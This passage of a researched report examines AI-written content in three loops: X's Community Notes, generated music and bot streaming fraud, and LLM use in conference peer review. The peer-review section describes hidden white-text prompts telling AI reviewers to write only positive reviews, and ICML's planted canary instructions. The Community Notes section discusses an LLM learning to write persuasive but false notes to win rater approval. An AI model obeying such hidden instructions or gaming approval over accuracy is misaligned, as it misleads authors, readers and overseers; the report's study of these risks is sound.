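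The real algorithm also pulls every intercept towards zero with a fixed strength that a few ratings can't overcome. If that pull had the weight of 2.5 ratings (a made-up value), the third note's intercept after *n* ratings would be 0.5*n*/(*n* + 2.5), which is 0.33 with five ratings, 0.40 with ten and 0.48 with fifty. A note needs about ten ratings to appear in practice, according to Miller and colleagues.

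Most notes never get a decision. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes were still waiting for more ratings. Some had many ratings, but only from one side.

### From draft to training signal

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed the arrangement that X now uses, in which both people and LLMs write notes but only people rate them. Some of its co-authors work on Community Notes at X. X announced a pilot in summer 2025 and said that bots "must earn the ability to write notes", according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

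The proposal also describes how to train LLMs on the ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A second model would learn to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The system would use these predicted ratings to calculate the note's expected intercept. The LLM that wrote the draft would receive that number as its reward, which would be low if one group of raters liked the draft and the other disliked it.

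X's largest AI writer, the Community Writer, already learns from raters. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the chatbot Grok. A note starts when users request one for a post or ask "@grok is this true?" under it. These requests put the post into feeds for AI writers. Every approved writer can read the smallest feed, which receives about 428 posts a day, each with several explicit requests. The largest feed receives about 24,400 posts a day, many with only a single hint that something is wrong. X opens it only to writers whose recent published notes outnumber their rejected ones by at least 100.

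A small neural network then estimates whether a post is likely to get a published note. If so, two versions of Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, research the post and write up to three drafts each. Other models choose the best drafts and reject those that raters would probably dislike, that repeat past mistakes, or whose sources don't match the images in the post. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The first filter passed 116,649 of them, the Grok models drafted notes for 76,787, the writer submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946.

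The writer keeps checking a note after submitting it. Every 60 seconds, a statistical model uses the ratings so far, divided into left, centre and right, to estimate whether the note will succeed. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings. The outcomes then help train the fine-tuned Grok, the post filter and the model that predicts raters' reactions, so today's ratings influence which notes future raters see.

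Raters therefore make the final decision, but only on the notes left after software has filtered them. An AI filter can't publish a note, but it can prevent one from reaching a human rater. People can make up for this by writing a note themselves, and they often do. In June, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI note, not even a deleted one.

### Half the visible notes within nine months

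In an early count reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, Columbia University's Tow Center found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that appeared each day. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that by 18 November 2025 one bot, Zesty Walnut Grackle, had published 1,143 notes in under three months, more than any other contributor. The R Street Institute counted 93 notes by AI accounts in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Indicator, where Mantzarlis writes, reported that eight AI contributors produced 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared.

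The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. They describe AI writing as an addition to human work, but their figures suggest that it has also replaced some. If the Community Writer's 52% share in June still held in September, all other writers together produced about 89% of the earlier total (0.48 × 1.86). The number of human notes that reached the public would then have fallen by at least 11%.

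Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose interest in writing notes once LLMs did it at scale, and that raters might too. The evidence so far is mixed. The R Street Institute found that people continued to propose between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through early 2026. Indicator counted an 8.4% drop in the number of people who wrote at least one note a month. It also reported that the contributor community shrank during 2025, when AI notes were still a small share, so something other than AI must explain much of that decline.

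On 42% of the posts with published notes in June, no person had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But perhaps nobody would have written one anyway, or would-be writers gave up because the AI had already written one. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right, and each has different consequences for how many people will write notes in the future.

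A small number of operators also do most of the AI writing. Of 65 AI accounts that had begun the approval process, 19 were still active, and several of those belong to the Community Writer. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, and its software is open source. However, X's terms forbid developers to train a foundation model on X's content, which may make the specially trained Grok hard to copy. X's parent company now writes most of the notes, although it doesn't decide which ones appear.

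### Do raters prefer AI notes?

The R Street study and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) both found that AI notes are more likely to appear than human ones across the whole platform. But when AI and human notes on the same posts are compared, the AI notes are less likely to appear.

| Study | What it compares | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
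|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study succeeded twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI advantage in the first two rows may therefore come from working on posts where notes are more likely to succeed.

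But the comparison in the last row is unfair to the AI. Li and Bakker's AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, and when a person and the AI both wrote notes on a post, the person had usually written first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22, and the algorithm keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

To get around this, Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 individual ratings from 42,521 people on 1,614 AI notes and 1,332 human ones. Their AI system used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the notes. Centrist raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. AI notes did better on average across the political spectrum, as the researchers conclude, but in the same statistical model their advantage was about 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. In another version of the model,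 which treats viewpoint as continuous, the advantage disappears at a rater factor of about 0.55 and turns negative beyond it, where anything above 0.15 counts as right-leaning. An AI note can therefore do well with the centre and the left but still struggle to get the agreement it also needs from raters on the right.

The advantage also shrinks when the same people judge both notes. In 71% of these comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same score. Raters scored the AI note higher in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note higher in 13.2%.

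Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources than human notes, and less likely to call them argumentative or speculative. The AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The most common complaint in the R Street study was that the note wasn't needed. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

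AI writers have become faster as they gained access to larger feeds. The median post is about ten hours old when it enters the smallest feed and about three when it enters the largest. By June, the Community Writer had submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where both it and someone else wrote one. Ratings still take hours. In the R Street data, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

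### Ratings are the scarce resource

An LLM can write notes faster than volunteers can rate them. Li and colleagues listed overloaded raters among the main risks, since important notes could be overlooked. X responds by setting a daily quota for each AI writer based on its record. It subtracts the writer's rejected notes from its published ones and divides by the number submitted, leaving out of that total any notes with few ratings and no verdict. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. An AI writer with the average human record, 10.4% published and 9.0% rejected, could submit about five a day.

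The quotas and filters seem to save raters' time. The Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings in June and made up 52% of the published notes. But 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing.

The R Street Institute argues that directing raters to notes from proven AI writers could nearly double the number of AI notes that appear. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, against 68.5% of human ones. The institute's estimate applies each AI writer's own success rate to 7,040 notes that had too few ratings for a verdict. This assumes those notes are as good as the ones that reached a verdict, but raters may have skipped some because the notes were dull or the posts obscure. The success rate is also inflated when a writer deletes its weak notes before they get a bad verdict, as the Community Writer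 now does.

In February 2026, X tried Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes in their own words, and the system decides which suggestions to use in a revision. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, on 10,600 posts, up to 5 May. Raters found both the final version and the best version more helpful than the first draft, and notes with more revisions improved more.

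But only 1.8% of these notes appeared. If that figure counts every version separately, at most about 3.3% of the posts got a published collaborative note. These notes had a median of 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes, and only 41% of those who rated the first version came back for the second. The raters were also more polarised than usual, which makes agreement harder. Part of the reason may be that the posts were difficult or little seen, since 76.5% had no other proposed note.

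People contribute more information to this loop than to the ordinary one, because their suggestions can include facts that Grok missed. The system used 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source. But almost half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check, and 4.8% objected to using AI at all.

### Notes that persuade without being right

The most serious risk in Li and colleagues' list is that an LLM trained to please raters will learn to write convincing notes that are false. It could also assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted notes are false, and raters approve 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 57 notes appear, and 3 of them, about 5%, are false. If training makes the false notes as convincing as the true ones, 60 notes appear and 6 of them, 10%, are false. The share of false notes has nearly doubled,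 but X would give the writer a larger quota because more of its notes were approved.

Nobody has shown that this is happening. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues that judged 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers arrived. The evaluations by Li and Bakker, by De and colleagues and by X's own team measure how people rated AI notes, not how often the notes were true. Li and Bakker offer some indirect evidence on accuracy. Their AI writer cited sources with better accuracy records than the sources human writers cited, and dissatisfied raters were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect.

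Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistance as a defence, with one model arguing against a note and another arguing for it. The rater would then judge the arguments instead of researching the claim. They acknowledge that the assistants could make the same errors as the models that write the notes. X's source check has a similar weakness because a model does the checking. It compares a note with screenshots of the pages the note cites, which is a better test than predicting whether people will like the note.

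They still worried that LLMs would settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they proposed also rewarding drafts that are unusual in style or approach. In describing its own training, X mentions what people previously found helpful, but no reward for novelty. One of its filters also compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest published notes and 100 latest failures, which could discourage new approaches as well as repeated mistakes.

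### Agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between the camps is often a good proxy for truth, but it is still a proxy. People on opposite sides tend to be biased in different directions, so a note that both accept has been checked by people inclined to doubt different things. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, which includes whether it is clear and whether the post needed it. Both camps can also believe the same falsehood. One camp can keep a true but unwelcome note from appearing, which may be one reason only 5.7% of human notes on politics appeared in the R Street data, compared with 8.9% of human notes overall.

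Agreement between left and right is stronger evidence that a note is accurate when the two sides make their mistakes independently. If each side wrongly accepts 20% of false notes, and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false note only 4% of the time. If everyone instead follows the advice of the same chatbot, which wrongly accepts 10% of false notes, each rater becomes more accurate, but 10% of false notes now pass instead of 4%. The algorithm would still record agreement between left and right, although both sides had relied on the same chatbot's judgement.

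None of these studies measured how many raters consult chatbots. Some note writers do, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok's account on X as a source. Grok also answers questions publicly under posts, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* points out that these answers reach users who never asked, who may include raters. A rater could read Grok's answer about a post, approve a note that Grok wrote on the same subject, and so help train the next version of Grok to write similar notes.

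Li and colleagues recommend verifying that each rater is a real person, which keeps out automated accounts but wouldn't prevent this problem. The problem also wouldn't be visible in the ratings, which would look like growing consensus. To detect it, fact-checkers would have to test a sample of published notes against their own evidence, as Allen and colleagues did for vaccines.

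## Music streaming: generated songs played by bots and caught by classifiers

Someone who uses software to generate songs and automated accounts to play them on a music streaming service is both author and attacker. The service recommends songs partly based on past plays and runs classifiers to detect fraud, which makes it both curator and defender. Human subscribers still fund the royalties, even if they never hear one of these songs.

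### Payment from a shared pool

The large services generally put a percentage of their revenue into a pool and divide it in proportion to plays. At the French service Deezer, the pool is 70% of subscriber revenue, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026).

Suppose a month's pool holds $1,000,000 and people play songs 400 million times, so each play earns $0.0025. If someone adds 4 million fake plays, each play earns slightly less and the fake ones collect about $9,900, all of it from everyone else's share. (This ignores the small fees the fake accounts pay.) An artist who would have earned $1,000 gets $990 and is unlikely to notice.

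*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends pro-rata payment, arguing that it limits fraud by itself. Every added play makes all plays worth less, until another fake one costs more than it earns. But the limit can be high. In one example, if a fake play cost a tenth of a cent and none were caught, a single fraudster would earn the most by adding about 232 million plays, taking 37% of the revenue pool. If many fraudsters competed, fake plays would remain profitable until they reached 600 million, or 60% of all plays.

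Under the pool rule, a fake account can earn its owner far more than it costs. The main alternative, user-centric payment, divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played. If a fake account cost $12 a month and the service passed on 70%, its owner could get back at most $8.40, however many songs the account played.

### The case against Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, exploited that gap from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes many of his emails. In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation based on 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 listener accounts that each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the resulting 661,440 daily plays would bring in $1.2 million a year, or about $95 a month for every listener account.

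He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to register the accounts under invented names. He used family plans, which cost less per user, and debit cards issued to supposed employees of his company. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts.

Smith's harder problem was finding enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. Getting 661,440 plays a day on one song would attract attention, but spreading them over 200,000 songs, at three or four plays each, might not. Smith tried a music publicist's catalogue and sold fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough material. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, he turned to the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the revenue. The supplier called the product "instant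 music". Smith gave the files randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and artists' names, such as "Calm Knuckles".

Other companies noticed as early as October 2018, when a distributor, a firm that delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, told Smith that it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service accused him the following March, but he denied everything and continued. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the nonprofit that distributes some of the royalties owed to American songwriters, stopped paying him, and his representatives told it that his works were "human-authored". That April his songs had 81 million plays on YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

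Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64, less than the $10 million or more that the indictment alleged. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that the defence wanted probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. That harm may well have been negligible, as it would be in any theft from a large enough pool.

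### Half the uploads, at most 3% of the plays

Smith needed a specialist supplier, but anyone can now generate a complete song from a written prompt with services such as Suno and Udio. The best figures on how much of this music is uploaded to streaming services come from Deezer, and no other major service has published comparable ones, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms*. The table draws on Deezer's press releases, including *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

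| Period | Generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of all plays | Share of those plays judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | – | – |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% (2025 figure) |
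| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (2025 figure) |
| June 2026 | almost 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% | up to 85% (2025 figure) |

In November 2026 the count was still nearly 90,000 a day.

In January, Deezer (2026) explained that the fraudulent share in 2025 had reached 85% "depending on the month", so the 85% in the fraud column is a peak and not an average. The later releases repeat that figure, which means the column contains no measurement from 2026. All the figures depend on Deezer's own classifiers, and Deezer sells its AI-music detector to other companies. Any fake play Deezer misses counts as genuine listening.

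Dividing the number of generated tracks by their share of uploads gives a total of about 100,000 uploads a day in January 2025 and 170,000 in April 2026. Uploads of other music rose only from about 90,000 to 95,000 a day, so nearly all the growth came from generated tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* makes the same calculation for September 2025 and gets about 107,000. That is close to the data company Luminate's count of about 99,000 new recordings delivered to streaming platforms each day.

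Many uploads can attract little listening because uploading costs almost nothing, while each genuine play takes a few minutes of someone's time. Most generated tracks uploaded to Deezer are never played. Fraud produces the same pattern, because Smith wanted a huge catalogue so that each song would have few plays. Deezer attributes the low listening to its policy of not recommending generated songs. The policy probably contributes, but measuring how much would take figures from a service that does recommend them.

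If generated songs get 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those plays are fake, people choosing to listen to them account for only 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Most fraud seems to involve other songs. Deezer judged 8% of all plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, and fake plays of generated songs would make up at most 2.55 percentage points of that (85% of 3%), or about a third.

Many people have a few of these songs without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of more than 53,000 subscribers who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully generated track in their library. In a survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups of people, and a single track is enough to count a subscriber in the 57%. If each library held 500 songs picked at random, only about one song in 600 would have to be generated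 to reach that figure.

### How the detector works, and how well

Deezer's detector analyses the audio itself. Generators leave traces in the sound that listeners usually can't hear and that rarely occur in real recordings, and these traces differ from one generator to another. According to *ArtifactBench* (2026), Deezer's researchers trained a detector on real recordings passed through the audio-coding part of a generator. This keeps the music the same, so the main difference the detector can learn between the original and processed versions is the generator's traces.

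People are not much help in detecting generated songs. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell two generated songs and one real one apart. Random guessing on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate suggests that the generated songs misled people, unless the survey counted "don't know" as a failure.

Deezer claims the detector misses about two generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At the current volume of uploads, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day. Deezer puts the visible label on the whole album, which it says reduces errors. But it also says one detected track is enough for a label, so a human-made album of 12 songs has 12 chances to be labeled by mistake.

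Outside research gives reasons to expect detectors to do worse when uploaders try to hide that a song is generated. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) cites a test by Cros Vila and colleagues on a large collection of Suno and Udio tracks, which found that even simple changes such as resampling (storing the sound at a different number of measurements per second) could affect detectors. Deezer's researchers have also warned about altered audio and unfamiliar generators. *ArtifactBench* notes that published scores for different detectors are not comparable, because researchers use different training data and clip lengths.

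A proper independent test of a detector needs music known to be made by people as well as disguised machine-generated music. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) includes both. Its human set has 8,672 tracks uploaded before 2010, so any that a detector flags are almost certainly false alarms. Researchers use old web pages to check AI-text detectors for the same reason. The French royalty agency Sacem has licensed Deezer's tool, and the music magazine Billboard uses it for its charts, which shows some confidence in the tool but doesn't establish its error rate.

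### What happens to a detected song

Deezer removes songs it detects as AI-generated from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Without that rule, a fake play can both earn a royalty and make the song look popular to the recommender, which may then recommend it to real people. Removal breaks this feedback loop. A bot can still request the song directly, and listeners can still find it by searching, according to Clubic's *Musique générée par IA*.

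Deezer therefore also has to identify fake plays, whoever made the song, and it pays nothing for those it finds. Genuine plays of generated songs still earn royalties. In The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, defends this by saying the songs have value for the people who choose them. A filter due in December will let listeners hide fully generated songs from search results. It won't cover songs made with some AI help, which Lanternier says are harder to detect.

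In July 2026 Deezer also said it would take down generated tracks that fraudsters use and those that nobody has played for six months. A bot could get around the six-month rule by playing each track occasionally.

Other services rely more on rules for uploaders. Spotify said in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks, and it introduced policies on impersonation, spam and disclosure of AI use. Apple requires labels and distributors to disclose AI use, and Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially with AI. Disclosure depends on honesty, and Smith's representatives were claiming human authorship five years into the AI part of the scheme. Dünya's *Müzik sektöründe yapay zekâ dolandırıcılığı patladı* reports that record companies and distributors have also agreed on a Streaming Integrity Initiative, under which distributors would check uploaders' identity and rights before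 releasing a song.

### Checking the listener

The outside signal in this loop is a real customer choosing to play a song, which the service can check against its own records of payments, locations and listening times. According to *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025), Spotify's fraud models use location and listening patterns, and the company fines those responsible for too many fake plays. Such records can reveal accounts like Smith's. By Smith's own numbers, each account played 636 songs a day, so it would have had to start a new song every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, around the clock.

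Payment alone doesn't prove that anyone is listening. Smith paid for his accounts, largely out of earlier royalties, and they kept earning for years. Verifying that each account belonged to a different person would have been a much greater obstacle to someone running 10,000 of them.

Stricter checks can also hurt honest musicians. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that some companies market bot plays to musicians as a legitimate way to build an audience. An artist could hire such a company in good faith and lose royalties. Smith used this excuse in 2019, when he told a streaming service that he had worked with promoters who claimed to be legitimate.

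Even so, this loop is easier to police than one about facts or opinions, because a streaming service only has to establish whether a customer listened and doesn't have to judge the music. Community Notes needs raters who can judge a correction, and an answer engine has to work out whether a village has really been captured. The streaming service also controls the money, so it can withhold royalties while it investigates, and a fraudster has to give some name and account to collect them. There is no such payment to withhold from a propagandist, who succeeds as soon as their page turns up in a chatbot's answer.

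## Peer review: AI-written papers judged by AI-written reviews

Scientific conferences ask researchers to judge whether each other's papers are sound, new and important. Many authors now write with LLMs and many reviewers use them too, so one LLM may assess text that another wrote.

### How a conference chooses papers

In machine learning, a conference paper counts as a full publication. Three or four reviewers usually read each submission, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. The authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to the programme chairs, who run the process. Reviewers and chairs are the curators, and the chairs are also the main defenders.

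*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires each paper's authors to nominate one of themselves to review other people's papers. An area chair who blogs as leimao was assigned 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and describes giving up weekends to handle them in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. LLMs save time for both authors and reviewers, but authors who write faster submit more papers, which gives overworked reviewers another reason to use an LLM.

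Peer review was unreliable long before LLMs. In 2014 NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two independent committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about 25% of them, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, each would have rejected half of what the other accepted.

### What authors hand over

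The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires every 2027 submission to include a section on how the authors used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 of these sections, and none reported using no AI. In 61 papers AI had helped only with the text and similar tasks, in 37 also with code, and in another 37 with ideas, analysis or proofs. In 24 papers (15%), AI was reported to have done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. These figures rely on the authors' own accounts, and the researchers classified vague accounts at the lowest level of AI use that fit the wording.

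Authors don't always follow limits on AI writing. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view, and its 2026 rules required people to do most of the writing. NeurIPS ran the Pangram detector on the submissions. It flagged every passage as AI-generated in 28.2% of them, up from 8.2% a year earlier. The detector can flag a passage of 250 to 350 words when only part of it is machine-written, so the chairs repeated the test with shorter passages. They then rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review, a step called desk rejection, and asked for earlier drafts of another 123 as proof that the ideas were the authors' own.

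### One ICLR review in five

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine them. In November 2025 Pangram ran a detector on all the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% of them, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown: 43% were fully human, 22% lightly edited by AI, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited.

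As a control, Pangram ran the same detector on reviews from 2022. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited and none as fully generated. Pangram sells the detector, but the control makes it unlikely that ordinary human reviews account for much of the 21%. It can't show how often the detector labels LLM-polished human reviews as generated, because hardly anyone was polishing reviews that way in 2022. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews in which the detectors made this mistake frequently. Some of the 21% may therefore be reviews in which an LLM reworded a person's own judgement.

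If AI-generated reviews were spread at random, with four reviews per paper, about 61% of papers would have received at least one, 20% at least two, and one in 500 only AI-generated reviews. Pangram also found that 9% of submissions were more than half AI-generated. On the same assumption, about three papers in the whole conference would form a fully closed loop, in which the paper is mostly AI-generated and no human reviews it. The usual case is a human-written or mixed paper with one AI-generated review among several.

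ICLR allowed LLM use but required people to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. The organisers therefore didn't treat a positive detector result as proof of misconduct. They ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, so the chairs could consider this when judging quality. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flag for poor work lose their place in the reviewer pool.

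For papers, the organisers looked for references to publications that don't exist, which were easier to verify because they didn't have to decide who or what had written the paper. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search. It often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. According to ICLR's retrospective, every paper with a confirmed invented reference was rejected, though authors could appeal.

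### Text that only a machine reads

An author who expects an LLM to review a paper can include instructions to the LLM in the text. In July 2025 *Nature* found 18 preprints, papers posted online before review, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Their authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The instructions were usually in white text on a white page and told the model to write only a positive review. Eighteen is tiny compared with the number of submissions to a single conference, but it includes only the cases somebody found. *PhantomLint* (2025) mentions that ICML's organisers discovered similar text in papers they had already accepted.

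*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) classes hiding prompts in a manuscript as research misconduct and reports that one author defended it as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules. A test would only need the model to include a harmless telltale phrase, but an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author if nobody notices. ICLR 2026 treated hidden instructions as collusion, and ICML announced "cascading desk rejections" for them, so an offender can lose more than one paper.

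Organisers can search papers for hidden text, but they can't easily forbid authors from improving their prose. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview, reports an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Conferences accept a fairly stable share of submissions, so if every author did this, nobody would gain much. But authors who didn't would fall behind, so each has a reason to rewrite their papers for AI reviewers.

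### The same trick, used on reviewers

ICML was stricter than ICLR in 2026 about the use of LLMs in reviewing. Its organisers surveyed past reviewers, found them split, and wrote two policies, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). The conservative policy banned LLMs from reviewing altogether. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of papers. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the conservative one.

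The organisers used the attackers' method to enforce the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to use both in the review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, the review would usually contain both phrases. The chance of drawing a given pair is less than one in ten billion, and a person checked every match.

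The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author nominated to review on each paper's behalf had broken the ban. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) concede that the trap was easy to avoid and had been public knowledge for most of the review period.

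The trap probably missed most violations. The ban covered 7,041 papers whose authors had required it, which even at three reviews each comes to about 21,000 reviews. The trap caught under 4% of that number. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. Many may have asked it about the paper and written the review themselves, which a hidden phrase would not reveal. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one use it forbade.

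NeurIPS has since hidden instructions in the papers it sends out for review, to catch AI-written reviews. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the hidden text in one paper because he converts papers to Word files before reviewing them. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He told The Transmitter that others may have made the same mistake without finding out (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

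ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one policy or the other. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01. This is good evidence that the choice of policy hardly mattered, but weaker evidence about the effect of using LLMs. Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. If LLM-assisted reviews scored papers 0.2 points higher, a gap of 15 percentage points in their use would move the average by only 0.03. Reviewers' accounts suggest a much wider gap in use, but the most common uses they reported were polishing text and understanding the paper, which might not affect the score.

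### Official AI reviews

Conferences have also tested AI openly. For ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues built a system of five LLM steps that commented on reviews rather than papers. Its comments suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages reviewers might have missed and flagged rude remarks. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 44,831 reviews to the system, which commented on 18,946 of them. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though in all 100 the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions.

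Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about three percentage points.

A year later the AAAI conference had an AI system write a complete review of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that this took under a day and cost less than $1 a paper. The system examined each paper's framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Each AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score and was added to at least two human reviews.

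In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also found the AI reviews more prone to nitpicking and to making technical errors. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because the AI reviews had no scores and so couldn't directly get a paper rejected. Among committee members, 46.6% thought the AI had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty spotting, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

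The team then had an LLM insert errors into papers published at the previous year's conference and measured how often the system's reviews mentioned those errors.

| Planted error concerns | Errors planted | Found with one simple prompt | Found by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Experiments | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Framing of the problem | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
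| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
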